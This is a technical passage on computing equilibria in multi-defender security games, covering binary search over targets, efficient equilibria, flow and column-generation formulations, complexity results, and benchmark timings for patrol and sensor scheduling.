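In general, the last two columns are 4 log₂ *T* and 2 log₂ *T*, with the logarithm rounded up. Turning a target into coverage levels for the two defenders may take two more programs, for *M*₁(*P*₂(*t*)) and *M*₂(*P*₁(*t*)), if the search has not already solved them.

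How much this saves depends on how soon the scan would have succeeded. In the three-target example, a scan that starts at target 1 succeeds immediately, after three programs, so binary search would be a waste of effort. But suppose there are 1,000 targets, the defenders rank them in opposite orders, and each defender has one guard who can stand at any target. A guard can guarantee 1/*n* to each of *n* targets, so each defender can hold the other at the first 501 targets in the other's order. Only the two targets in the middle are in both segments. A scan down either defender's order solves about 2,000 programs before it reaches one of them. (With guards this simple, nobody would need a linear program, but evenly matched patrols with opposed aims could take just as long.)

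Comparing the number of programs slightly overstates binary search's advantage over a scan. When a scan follows a preference order, each program differs from a previous one by a single constraint, so a solver that starts from that earlier program's solution often finishes quickly.

Rounding can affect either method when an equilibrium depends on an exact tie, as both equilibria do in the three-target example. Software should therefore accept near-ties, or at least report them.

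The one-defender method has no comparable shortcut in general, because its candidate targets have no natural order in which all the successes come first.

### Equilibria that both defenders dislike

In an equilibrium, the attack can fall on one target even though both defenders would prefer it to fall on another. Song and colleagues give an example with three targets and two defenders, each with one guard who can stand at any target. Both defenders most prefer an attack on target 1, then 2, then 3. If both guards stand at target 1, the total coverage is (2, 0, 0), and the attack can fall on target 2.

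Neither defender can improve this result alone. If defender 1 moves its guard away, target 1 still has coverage 1 from defender 2. To send the attack to target 1, defender 1 would have to give targets 2 and 3 coverage of more than 1 each, but it can give them only ½ each. Yet if both guards stayed at home, no target would have any coverage, and an attack on target 1 would be an equilibrium that both defenders prefer.

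The loss can be much larger than one place in the ranking. With 1,000 targets and the same kind of guards, each defender can spread its coverage over their 500 favourite targets, putting 1/500 on each. Neither defender can then put more than 1/500 on every one of the other 500 targets, so an attack on their shared 501st choice is an equilibrium.

Song and colleagues call an equilibrium inefficient if both defenders prefer some other target to the attacked one. They prove that an efficient equilibrium always exists. If *t* is an equilibrium target and both defenders prefer *j*, then *j* is in both initial segments and is also an equilibrium target. Moving from *t* to *j* improves the result for both defenders, and there are finitely many targets, so such moves must stop.

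The simplest way to get an efficient equilibrium is to scan the targets in one defender's order of preference. If both defenders preferred another target to the first one that passes, that target would also pass, and the scan would have reached it earlier. The shorter version of binary search also gives an efficient equilibrium, because it returns defender 1's favourite equilibrium target. A scan in arbitrary order may not. In the three-guard-position example above, starting from target 3 would produce target 2.

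Once the defenders know all the equilibrium targets, they can list the efficient ones without solving another linear program. They go through them in defender 1's order of preference, best first, and keep each target that defender 2 prefers to every target kept so far. In the earlier three-target example with opposite preferences, this keeps both target 1 and target 2, so efficiency doesn't decide between them.

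### More than two defenders

With three defenders, coverage that one defender provides to hold a second may help a third. Suppose the targets are A, B and C, and each defender has one guard who can stand at any target. Defenders 1 and 3 most prefer an attack on A, then B, then C, while defender 2 has the reverse order. Defender 2 covers A with probability ½ and defender 3 covers C with probability ½, so the attack falls on B.

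If these two were alone, neither could gain by deviating. But defender 1 can now put ¾ on B and ¼ on C. The totals become ½, ¾ and ¾, and the attack moves to A. Defender 1 could not have covered both B and C above ½ alone, but defender 3 was already covering C. (The game does have an equilibrium. If defenders 1 and 3 each put ½ on B and ½ on C, defender 2 can't move the attack away from A.)

Song and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for any number of defenders if the subset rule holds and all schedules are monotone. A schedule is monotone if, whenever its defender would rather see one target attacked than another, it covers the first target no more than the second.

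Their algorithm makes a table with a row for each defender and a column for each target. The entry for defender *i* and target *t* is *M*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ(*t*)), the most that the defender can guarantee to *t* and every target it likes less. For *n* defenders, this means *nT* maximin values. Here is a case where each defender has just one schedule:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender 1** (prefers A, then B, then C) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
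| **Defender 2** (prefers B, then C, then A) | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| **Defender 3** (prefers C, then B, then A) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Column maximum** | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The algorithm leaves B uncovered because B has the smallest column maximum, 3. Every other target gets that much coverage from a defender with the largest entry in that target's column, so defender 2 puts 3 on A, defender 1 puts 3 on C, and defender 3 stays at home.

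Defender 1 would prefer an attack on A, but it would have to raise B above 3 and can put only 2 there. Defender 3 would prefer an attack on C, but it can raise B only to 3, and the tie is broken against it. Defender 2 already prefers an attack on B to an attack on any other target.

The general proof follows the same lines. Let *k* be the chosen target and *F* its column maximum, and suppose first that no other column has the same maximum. A defender that has to cover another target has an entry above *F* there, but at most *F* at *k*. Its entries can't fall as it goes down its order of preference, so it must prefer *k* to the other target. It can deliver the required coverage by running the schedule that most heavily covers its favourite assigned target and trimming the surplus. Every target that it prefers to *k* gets coverage *F* from another defender, so it can redirect the attack to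 one of them only by raising the coverage of *k* above *F*.

Monotonicity makes this last step impossible. Among *k* and the targets the defender likes less, *k* always has the least coverage, so the most coverage the defender can put on *k* is also the most it can guarantee to the whole group, and this is at most *F*. In the game with three guards, defender 1 could put coverage of 1 on B alone but guarantee only ½ to both B and C, and it used this difference to move the attack.

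If several columns share the smallest maximum, the wrong choice among them might force the defender to cover a target that it prefers to *k*. Song and colleagues show that one of the tied targets always avoids this problem.

The same observation about the least-covered target makes the linear programs unnecessary. With monotone schedules, *M*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ(*t*)) is the largest coverage that any of defender *i*'s schedules puts on *t*. The defenders can fill in the whole table by reading their lists of schedules once.

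Monotonicity is a strong assumption because it rules out any route that covers a low-priority neighbourhood more heavily than a high-priority one, even if the only road to the important neighbourhood runs through the unimportant one and patrols lose officers along the way. In the earlier two-defender example, defender 1's schedule (2, 1, 0) is not monotone. The subset rule would let the defender trim such schedules until they were monotone, but trimming (2, 1, 0) this way would leave no coverage.

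In *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, Zhang (2025) takes a different approach to defenders who disagree. A mediator coordinates the defenders as in a correlated equilibrium, while the attacker gets no recommendation and plays a best response to the team's strategy. Zhang proves that such an equilibrium always exists in finite games, however many defenders there are. In one example with two defenders, the mediator raises their combined payoff to 10.5, from about 9.3 in their best equilibrium without a mediator.

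The computation is still hard with a mediator. Zhang proves that finding an equilibrium of this kind is PPAD-complete, like finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game, and that finding the best one for the team is NP-hard. In zero-sum games, a linear program is enough if each defender's payoff and the team's total rise and fall together whenever that defender changes its action. Defenders who can move the attack in opposite directions break this condition, because the total would have to rise both when one of them moved the attack from the market to the warehouse district and when the other moved it back.

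### Running times on synthetic games

Song and colleagues tested their algorithms on three families of synthetic games, with 100 trials for each setting and random preference orders:

- **Random schedules.** These are the games with random whole-number coverage from the solver timings described earlier.
- **Checkpoints on a grid.** City police and a VIP security detail guard an event in Manhattan, which the model represents as a square grid of 16 to 100 buildings. Each checkpoint covers all buildings within a given radius.
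- **Patrols through layers.** Each patrol crosses a layered network and can move up or down by at most one position between layers. The possible routes are too numerous to list, so these tests used a more compact description of coverage.

With two defenders, the running time grew faster than linearly with the number of targets in all three families. Song and colleagues explain this growth in the random games by noting that, with more targets, the scan may have to test more candidates and each linear program is larger. Binary search would reduce only the number of candidates tested. The time grew only linearly with the number of schedules, as described earlier, and the radius of the checkpoints made no appreciable difference. In the tests with more defenders and monotone schedules, the time grew linearly with the numbers of defenders and schedules, but again faster than linearly with the number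 of targets.

Random preferences are an easy case for a well-ordered scan. If two defenders are evenly matched, each can hold the other at roughly half the targets. With independent random rankings, each of the first few targets in defender 1's order has about an even chance of being in *H*₂, so a scan in that order should need only about two candidates on average, however many targets there are. The same scan needed 500 candidates when the two guards had opposite preferences, so timings on random games are a poor guide to how long the scan takes when agencies' priorities conflict.

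Song and colleagues also counted the efficient equilibrium targets. They report that the number rose linearly with *T*, while the share fell and then levelled off at around 100 targets. This is hard to reconcile with independent random rankings. The target in place *k* of defender 1's order can be efficient only if defender 2 likes it better than all *k* − 1 targets before it, which has probability 1/*k*. The average number of efficient targets is therefore at most

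1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*T*,

or about 5.2 for 100 targets and 7.5 for 1,000. Their share has to keep falling towards zero.

The reported pattern fits the count of all equilibrium targets much better. If each segment contains about half the targets, about a quarter are in both, whatever *T* is. The published count may have included inefficient equilibria, or a slowly bending curve may have looked straight over the range tested.

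Another experiment measured what a defender loses by having a partner. A defender acting alone can cover nothing and have the attack fall on its favourite target. For a defender with a partner, Song and colleagues recorded how far down its ranking the attack fell in its best, average and worst efficient equilibrium. In the best case, the attack falls on the defender's favourite whenever that target is in the partner's segment, which should happen about half the time if the two are evenly matched and their rankings are random.

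Real geography may change the running times too. In *Layered Graph Security Games*, Černý, Ling and colleagues (2024) studied zero-sum games between one defender and one attacker, using maps of Lower Manhattan, a New York state park and part of the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. The values of the targets and the structure of the network often affected the running time more than the network's size did. The realistic benchmark games in *GUARD* (2025) also have only two players. A comparable test for several defenders would need each agency's actual ranking of the targets, which agencies have good reason to keep secret.

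## When there are too many schedules to list

The running times so far are polynomial in *S*, the number of schedules on the defender's list, but *S* itself can grow exponentially. In a layered network like those in Song and colleagues' tests, a patrol can move up or down by at most one position between layers. If it may start anywhere in the first layer, and each layer has five neighbourhoods, it has 39,371 possible routes through ten layers and about 912 million through twenty.

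The number of roads grows much more slowly than the number of routes. Each pair of adjacent layers has 13 roads between them, so ten layers have 9 × 13 = 117 roads and twenty layers have 247. A defender can use this to avoid listing the routes.

### Replacing routes with flows

Instead of a weight for every route, the defender chooses a flow *f*(*e*) for every road *e*, which is the share of the force that travels along it. The flow through a neighbourhood is the total on the roads into it or, in the first layer, on the roads out of it. Let *c*(*j*) be the coverage that neighbourhood *j* gets when the whole force passes through. The maximin program becomes:

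maximize *h*, subject to

- *h* ≤ *c*(*j*) × (flow through *j*) for every target *j* in *U*,
- flow in = flow out for every neighbourhood between the first and last layers,
- the flows out of the first layer add up to one, and *f*(*e*) ≥ 0 for every road *e*.

If *U* contains all 50 neighbourhoods, this program has 118 variables and 91 constraints. The program with a weight for each route has 39,372 variables and 51 constraints.

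Both programs have the same maximum. The defender can turn any mixture of routes into a flow by adding up the weights of the routes that use each road. To turn a flow back into routes, the defender follows roads with positive flow from the first layer to the last, gives that route a weight equal to the smallest flow on any of its roads, subtracts this amount from each of them, and repeats until no flow is left. Each round empties at least one road, so the ten-layer network needs at most 117 routes.

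For example, suppose there are three layers, with A and B in the first, C and D in the second, and E and F in the third. The flows are 0.5 on A–C, 0.1 on A–D, 0.4 on B–D, 0.3 on C–E, 0.2 on C–F and 0.5 on D–F. The route A–C–E can take 0.3, which uses all the flow on C–E. Then A–C–F takes the remaining 0.2 on A–C, A–D–F takes 0.1, and B–D–F takes 0.4.

The defender can also draw a route directly from the flow. The patrol starts at A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and at each neighbourhood it picks the next road with probability proportional to the flow. From C, it goes to E with probability 0.6 or F with probability 0.4. This reproduces the flow on every road. No other mixture that does so has higher entropy, which helps against an attacker who watches patrols in real time.

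Song and colleagues point out that the method works on any loop-free network of one-way roads with a start and an end. Their equilibrium algorithm uses only coverage vectors, so the four-value test needs no change.

Flows record how much of the force reaches a neighbourhood but not how it got there. So if a patrol protects a place only after spending two time steps there, the network needs separate copies of that place for the first and second steps.

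### Generating schedules as they are needed

Many patrol problems have no convenient map of this kind. Column generation, named after the columns of the schedule matrix, is a more general method. The defender starts with a few schedules and solves the maximin program for those alone. The solver returns a value *r* and an attack distribution *y* against which no schedule on the short list collects more than *r*. The defender then searches all feasible schedules, without listing them, for the one that collects the most against *y*.

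This search is the best-schedule problem: given a weight *w*(*j*) on each target, find the feasible schedule *s* with the largest Σ_j *w*(*j*) *s*(*j*). If this sum exceeds *r*, the defender adds *s* to the list and solves the program again. Otherwise, *y* satisfies the dual constraint for every schedule, including those not on the list, so the current mixture is optimal.

Here is the method on the schedules *s*₁ = (4, 1, 0), *s*₂ = (0, 2, 3) and *s*₃ = (1, 1, 1), starting with *s*₃ alone:

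| Round | Schedules on the list | Value | Attack distribution | Best schedule | It collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | *s*₃ | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | *s*₁ | 4 |
| **2** | *s*₁, *s*₃ | 1 | (0, 0, 1) | *s*₂ | 3 |
| **3** | *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ | 1.6 | (0.2, 0.8, 0) | *s*₁ or *s*₂ | 1.6 |

In the first round every attack distribution is optimal, because *s*₃ covers the targets equally, and the table assumes that the solver returned (1, 0, 0). Adding *s*₁ rules out that distribution but doesn't raise the value, since *s*₁ misses target 3. The value rises only after the defender adds *s*₂. In the third round no schedule collects more than 1.6, so the defender stops, with no weight left on *s*₃, the starting schedule.

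With three schedules, the method saves nothing. But the third round would still have ended the search if there had been a million other schedules, as long as none of them collected more than 1.6 against (0.2, 0.8, 0).

The defender can also stop early with a known bound on the error. By weak duality, the amount the winner collects is always an upper limit on the maximin coverage. After the second round, the defender knows that this coverage lies between 1 and 3.

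The defender can find the best schedule on the layered network quickly. Working from the first layer to the last, the defender calculates the most weight that any route can collect by the time it reaches each neighbourhood. This total is the neighbourhood's own weight plus the largest total among the neighbourhoods that lead to it. The calculation uses each of the 117 roads once.

The method also works for the one-defender program that tests a candidate target *k*. Let *y*(*j*) be the solver's multiplier on the constraint that compares the attacker's payoffs at *j* and *k*. The weight on each other target is then *d*(*j*) *y*(*j*), and the weight on *k* is

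*b*(*k*) − *d*(*k*) Σ_j *y*(*j*).

A schedule joins the list if the total weight on the targets it covers exceeds the multiplier on the constraint that the schedule weights sum to one. The weight on target *k* can be negative, because covering *k* reduces the damage from an attack there but also makes the attacker less willing to choose it.

When the attacker also has too many options to list, such as paths through a city, the computation can start with a short list for each side. The defender and the attacker each add a best response to the other's current mixture, and the process stops when neither can find an improvement. Researchers call this method a double oracle because it uses a best-response solver, or oracle, for each side.

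In the worst case, column generation may add almost every schedule before it stops. Korzhyk and colleagues describe how to get a polynomial guarantee by solving the dual with the ellipsoid method. The dual has one constraint for each schedule, but the ellipsoid method can run without the full list as long as there is a way to find a constraint that the current *y* violates or confirm that there isn't one. Solving the best-schedule problem does this. The ellipsoid method is slow in practice, so people usually solve these games with column generation.

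### How hard is the best-schedule problem?

Xu proved in 2016 that the best-schedule problem largely determines how hard a security game is. Fix the family of feasible deployments and let the payoffs be anything. According to the theorem, algorithms that run in time polynomial in the number of targets exist either for all of these problems or for none of them:

- the best-schedule problem with non-negative weights,
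- a minimax strategy in zero-sum games,
- the defender's best commitment,
- the Nash equilibrium that is best, or worst, for the defender.

An algorithm for the best-schedule problem can be used to solve the zero-sum game, by the ellipsoid argument above. More surprisingly, an algorithm for the game can also be used to solve the best-schedule problem, even though solving a game might seem easier than maximizing an arbitrary weighted sum.

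Xu's proof first uses games to test whether a coverage vector is attainable under the subset rule. Take the marshal's tours (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the vector (0.6, 1, 0.5). Let the defender get 1/0.6, 1 and 1/0.5 for catching an attack on flights 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and nothing for missing one. A defender who could achieve this vector would get at least 1 on average wherever the attack fell. The best the marshal can actually guarantee is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the vector is out of reach. (If a target's coverage in the vector is zero, the game gives the defender 2 for catching an attack there and 1 for missing it.)

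A classical result by Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver shows that, given one known point in such a set, an algorithm that can tell which vectors belong to the set can be used to maximize any weighted sum over it in polynomial time. The answer may be a schedule with some zero-weight targets missing. Adding a tiny bonus to every target's weight prevents this, because a complete schedule then always has a higher total weight than one with targets missing.

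The result for Nash equilibria depends on the attacker getting the same payoff in every equilibrium. The defender's best-response payoff is normally a maximum over all the schedules, which is hard to maximize over attack distributions. But Xu shows that this payoff is linear over the attack distributions that occur in equilibrium, so a linear program can find the best and worst of them for the defender. By contrast, finding the best equilibrium for one player in ordinary two-player games is NP-hard.

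The part about commitment needs an extra condition, because the best-schedule problem in the theorem has only non-negative weights, but the weight on a candidate target *k* can be negative. Suppose one deployment protects every target and all the others leave *k* unprotected. With non-negative weights, the deployment that protects every target is always optimal. But a defender who strongly prefers the attack to fall on *k* may need to protect the other targets without protecting *k*, and computing how well it can do this may be NP-hard.

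The equivalence holds under the subset rule, because the defender can drop any target with a negative weight. It also holds if the best-schedule algorithm handles negative weights, as the one for layered networks does.

With that condition, the theorem turns questions about games into familiar questions about combinatorial optimization. Xu gives these examples:

| The defender's options | Best-schedule problem | Difficulty |
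|---|---|---|
| ***k* guards, each at any one target** | Pick the *k* largest weights | polynomial |
| **Guards who can each reach only certain single targets** | Matching guards to targets | polynomial |
| **Patrol boats moving through space and time** | Minimum-cost flow | polynomial |
| **Air marshals on tours of several flights** | Weighted coverage | NP-hard in general |
| **Airport screening teams that share equipment** | Packing | NP-hard in general |

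A particular game can be easy to solve even when the best-schedule problem for its deployments is hard. Xu's example has *n* junctions with a road between every two of them. The roads are the targets, and each of *k* guards stands at a junction and protects every road that meets it. The defender gets 1 if the attacked road is protected and 0 otherwise. Choosing the *k* junctions that protect the most weight is NP-hard for arbitrary weights on the roads.

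The game itself needs no algorithm because all the roads are alike. The defender chooses *k* junctions at random. With ten junctions and three guards, every deployment protects 24 of the 45 roads, so each road has coverage 24/45, or about 0.53. No mixture can do better against an attacker who picks a road at random.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns algorithms that work for all payoffs on the same deployments, and here the payoffs are equal. Even with equal payoffs, the problem is hard again when the defender wants to protect an arbitrary set *U* of roads. *M*(*U*) is 1 exactly when some *k* junctions together touch every road in *U*, and deciding whether such junctions exist is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

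### Coverage that no deployment can deliver

Korzhyk and colleagues show that, with several guards, a linear program may produce coverage that is impossible to achieve if it gives each guard separate probabilities for its own schedules instead of listing complete deployments. Such a program adds up the guards' probabilities at each target and caps the total at 1.

Their example has four targets at the corners of a square, with 1 and 2 on top and 3 below 2 and 4 below 1. The first guard can protect either horizontal pair, {1, 2} or {3, 4}. The second can protect either diagonal pair, {1, 3} or {2, 4}. If each guard uses each of its pairs half the time, every target gets ½ from the first guard and ½ from the second, so all four seem to have full protection. But a horizontal pair and a diagonal pair always share a target, so the two guards never reach more than three targets at once:

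| | Second guard at {1, 3} | Second guard at {2, 4} |
|---|---|---|
| **First guard at {1, 2}** | 4 is open | 3 is open |
| **First guard at {3, 4}** | 2 is open | 1 is open |

The best the defender can do is run the four combinations equally often, which gives each target a coverage of ¾.

The error comes from capping an average, as in the earlier example of two officers who toss a coin to choose one route for both. Target 1 has no guards a quarter of the time, one guard half the time and two guards a quarter of the time. The average is one guard, but the second guard's visits add nothing when the first is already there. Under additive coverage, those visits would count in full, so the guards' separate probabilities would give the right answer however the guards coordinated.

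Capped coverage is not a problem if the guards can always avoid overlapping. Suppose each guard protects one target at a time, the first splits its time equally between targets 1 and 2, and the second between targets 2 and 3. If they toss separate coins, they meet at target 2 a quarter of the time. They can share one coin instead, with the first guard going to target 1 and the second to target 2 on heads, and to targets 2 and 3 respectively on tails, so they never meet. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that such coordination is always possible for single targets, as long as the probabilities for each guard and for each target total at most 1. Korzhyk and colleagues use the theorem to turn the linear program's answer into a patrol plan in polynomial time.

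A defender whose patrol boats move through a network can also avoid the problem. The defender splits each place into two lanes, one that collects the target's weight but has room for only one boat, and another that collects nothing but has room for any number. Flow programs with whole-number capacities have whole-number solutions at the corners of their feasible regions, so every fractional optimum is a mixture of real deployments.

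Even when separate probabilities fail, the game may be easy to solve another way. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with six targets and three interchangeable guards, each protecting a pair of targets, where the feasible pairs form two triangles. The guards can protect at most five targets at once, although using each pair half the time seems to protect all six. Finding the best schedule for interchangeable guards who protect pairs is a variant of maximum-weight matching that can be solved in polynomial time. The defender can therefore solve the game through the dual and find the true maximin coverage, 5/6.

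The earlier complexity table lists the problem as NP-hard when guards have different abilities and schedules contain two targets. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that it remains NP-hard even if every schedule pairs a target from one group with a target from another, such as an outbound flight with a return flight.

Their proof that schedules of three targets make the game NP-hard, even with interchangeable guards, uses a problem called exact cover by triples. Given n elements and a list of triples of those elements, the problem is to decide whether n/3 of the triples can cover every element. In the corresponding game, each element is a target, each triple is a schedule, and the defender has n/3 guards. The defender gets 1 if the attacked target has a guard and 0 otherwise. It can guarantee a payoff of 1 only if every deployment it uses protects every target. The schedules in such a deployment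 cover all the elements, so solving the game determines whether a cover exists.

Suppose two guards protect six targets, and each guard can cover one of the triples {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6, 1}. Any two of these triples leave exactly one of targets 2, 4 and 6 uncovered, so the maximin coverage is 2/3. Adding the triple {4, 5, 6} raises it to 1.

These results are about the worst case. They leave room for methods that usually finish quickly, and for approximations.

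### Double oracles on realistic maps

The *GUARD* benchmark tests such methods on games built from public data, because the target values that security agencies use are secret. Its wildlife games use 3,183 recorded positions of six elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. Its city games combine New York street maps with census data. In these games, the value of each piece of infrastructure depends on its type and the number of people nearby.

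In the schedule version of the double oracle, the defender's best response is an integer program that picks one schedule for each guard and counts each protected target's weight once, even if several guards protect it. The attacker adds the most attractive target. One Lobéké game with two ranger patrols, 12 targets and nine time steps has 1,849 deployments in full. The double oracle stopped after 35 rounds and 0.11 seconds, with 31 deployments and 10 targets on its lists.

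Games in which patrols move step by step took much longer to solve. A nine-step game in Manhattan's Chinatown, with three patrols and three simultaneous attacks, took 38 minutes, although the final lists had only 41 and 43 entries. A linear program of that size takes a small fraction of a second to solve, so almost all the time must have gone into finding best responses.

The schedule version avoids listing the combinations of schedules, but it still needs a list of schedules for each guard, which can be long. The software builds these lists by trying sets of targets and the orders in which a patrol could visit them, which becomes slow when there are many targets or time steps.

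The benchmark is another reason to be careful with timings on random games. In a Chinatown game with three patrols, finding the best commitment by solving a linear program for each target took 838 seconds, and the answer mixed 14 deployments. With the same map and schedules but random target values, it took 116 seconds, and the answer was a single deployment. When values are random, the defender can easily find a target that attracts the attacker but matters little to the defender.

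### Approximate solutions by updating weights

A defender who can accept a small error can replace the linear program with a simple iterative method. The defender starts with equal attack probabilities and finds the best schedule against them. It then lowers each target's attack probability according to how much coverage that schedule gives it, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and repeats. Later schedules therefore concentrate on targets that earlier ones covered poorly. The average of all the schedules chosen approaches a maximin mixture.

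This also works when the defender can solve the best-schedule problem only approximately. The best schedule collects at least *M*(*U*) against any attack distribution, so if the defender always finds a schedule that collects at least a fraction α of what the best one does, the average mixture guarantees almost α*M*(*U*). When guards are interchangeable and coverage is capped, the defender can add one guard at a time, placing each where it collects the most new weight. This greedy method always collects at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best schedule does.

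Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection*, use weight updates to decide where cameras and other sensors should point. Each sensor has four possible orientations, so ten sensors have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint schedules. The intruder chooses a path, and the defender's score is −log of the probability that every sensor misses the intruder. The sensors miss independently, so this probability is a product and the score is a sum with one term for each sensor. The defender can therefore choose the best orientation for each sensor separately against the current path probabilities, comparing 40 options for ten sensors instead of more than a million.

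As written, their algorithm still calculates a probability for every joint schedule in each round, which would again require the million entries. That step is unnecessary because adding the sensors' separate scores for each path gives the same result.

If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the intruder has *n* paths, the error after *R* rounds is at most

√(2 ln *n* / *R*) + (ln *n*) / *R*.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of sensors, but halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. For 50 paths and an error of 0.001, the bound requires about 7.8 million rounds. That seems to be far more than necessary, since the scores in Bhargav and colleagues' simulations with five sensors settled within a few hundred rounds.

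They compared running times with two to eight sensors and 50 paths through a grid of nine rooms. Eight sensors have 65,536 joint schedules. For an error of 0.001, their method was faster than both a standard linear program and a weight-update method that doesn't treat the sensors separately, but their solver licence limited the linear program to 2,000 strategies, so they could compare against it only up to five sensors. They did not test column generation, which could use the same shortcut to find the best joint schedule.

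They also use the game's value to place the sensors, adding one at a time wherever it raises the value most. In tests small enough to check every placement, this greedy method reached 92% of the best value on average and found the best placement in more than half of the cases.

The shortcut depends on averaging the logarithm of the miss probability rather than the probability itself. Suppose there are two separate paths and two sensors, each of which detects an intruder on the path it watches with probability 0.8. If each sensor always watches a different path, an intruder gets through with probability 0.2. If both watch the same path, chosen by a coin toss, the average score on each path is the same, but the intruder gets through with probability ½ × 0.04 + ½ × 1 = 0.52. A defender who cares about the actual chance of a miss has to account for overlaps, and can then no longer choose each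 sensor's orientation separately.
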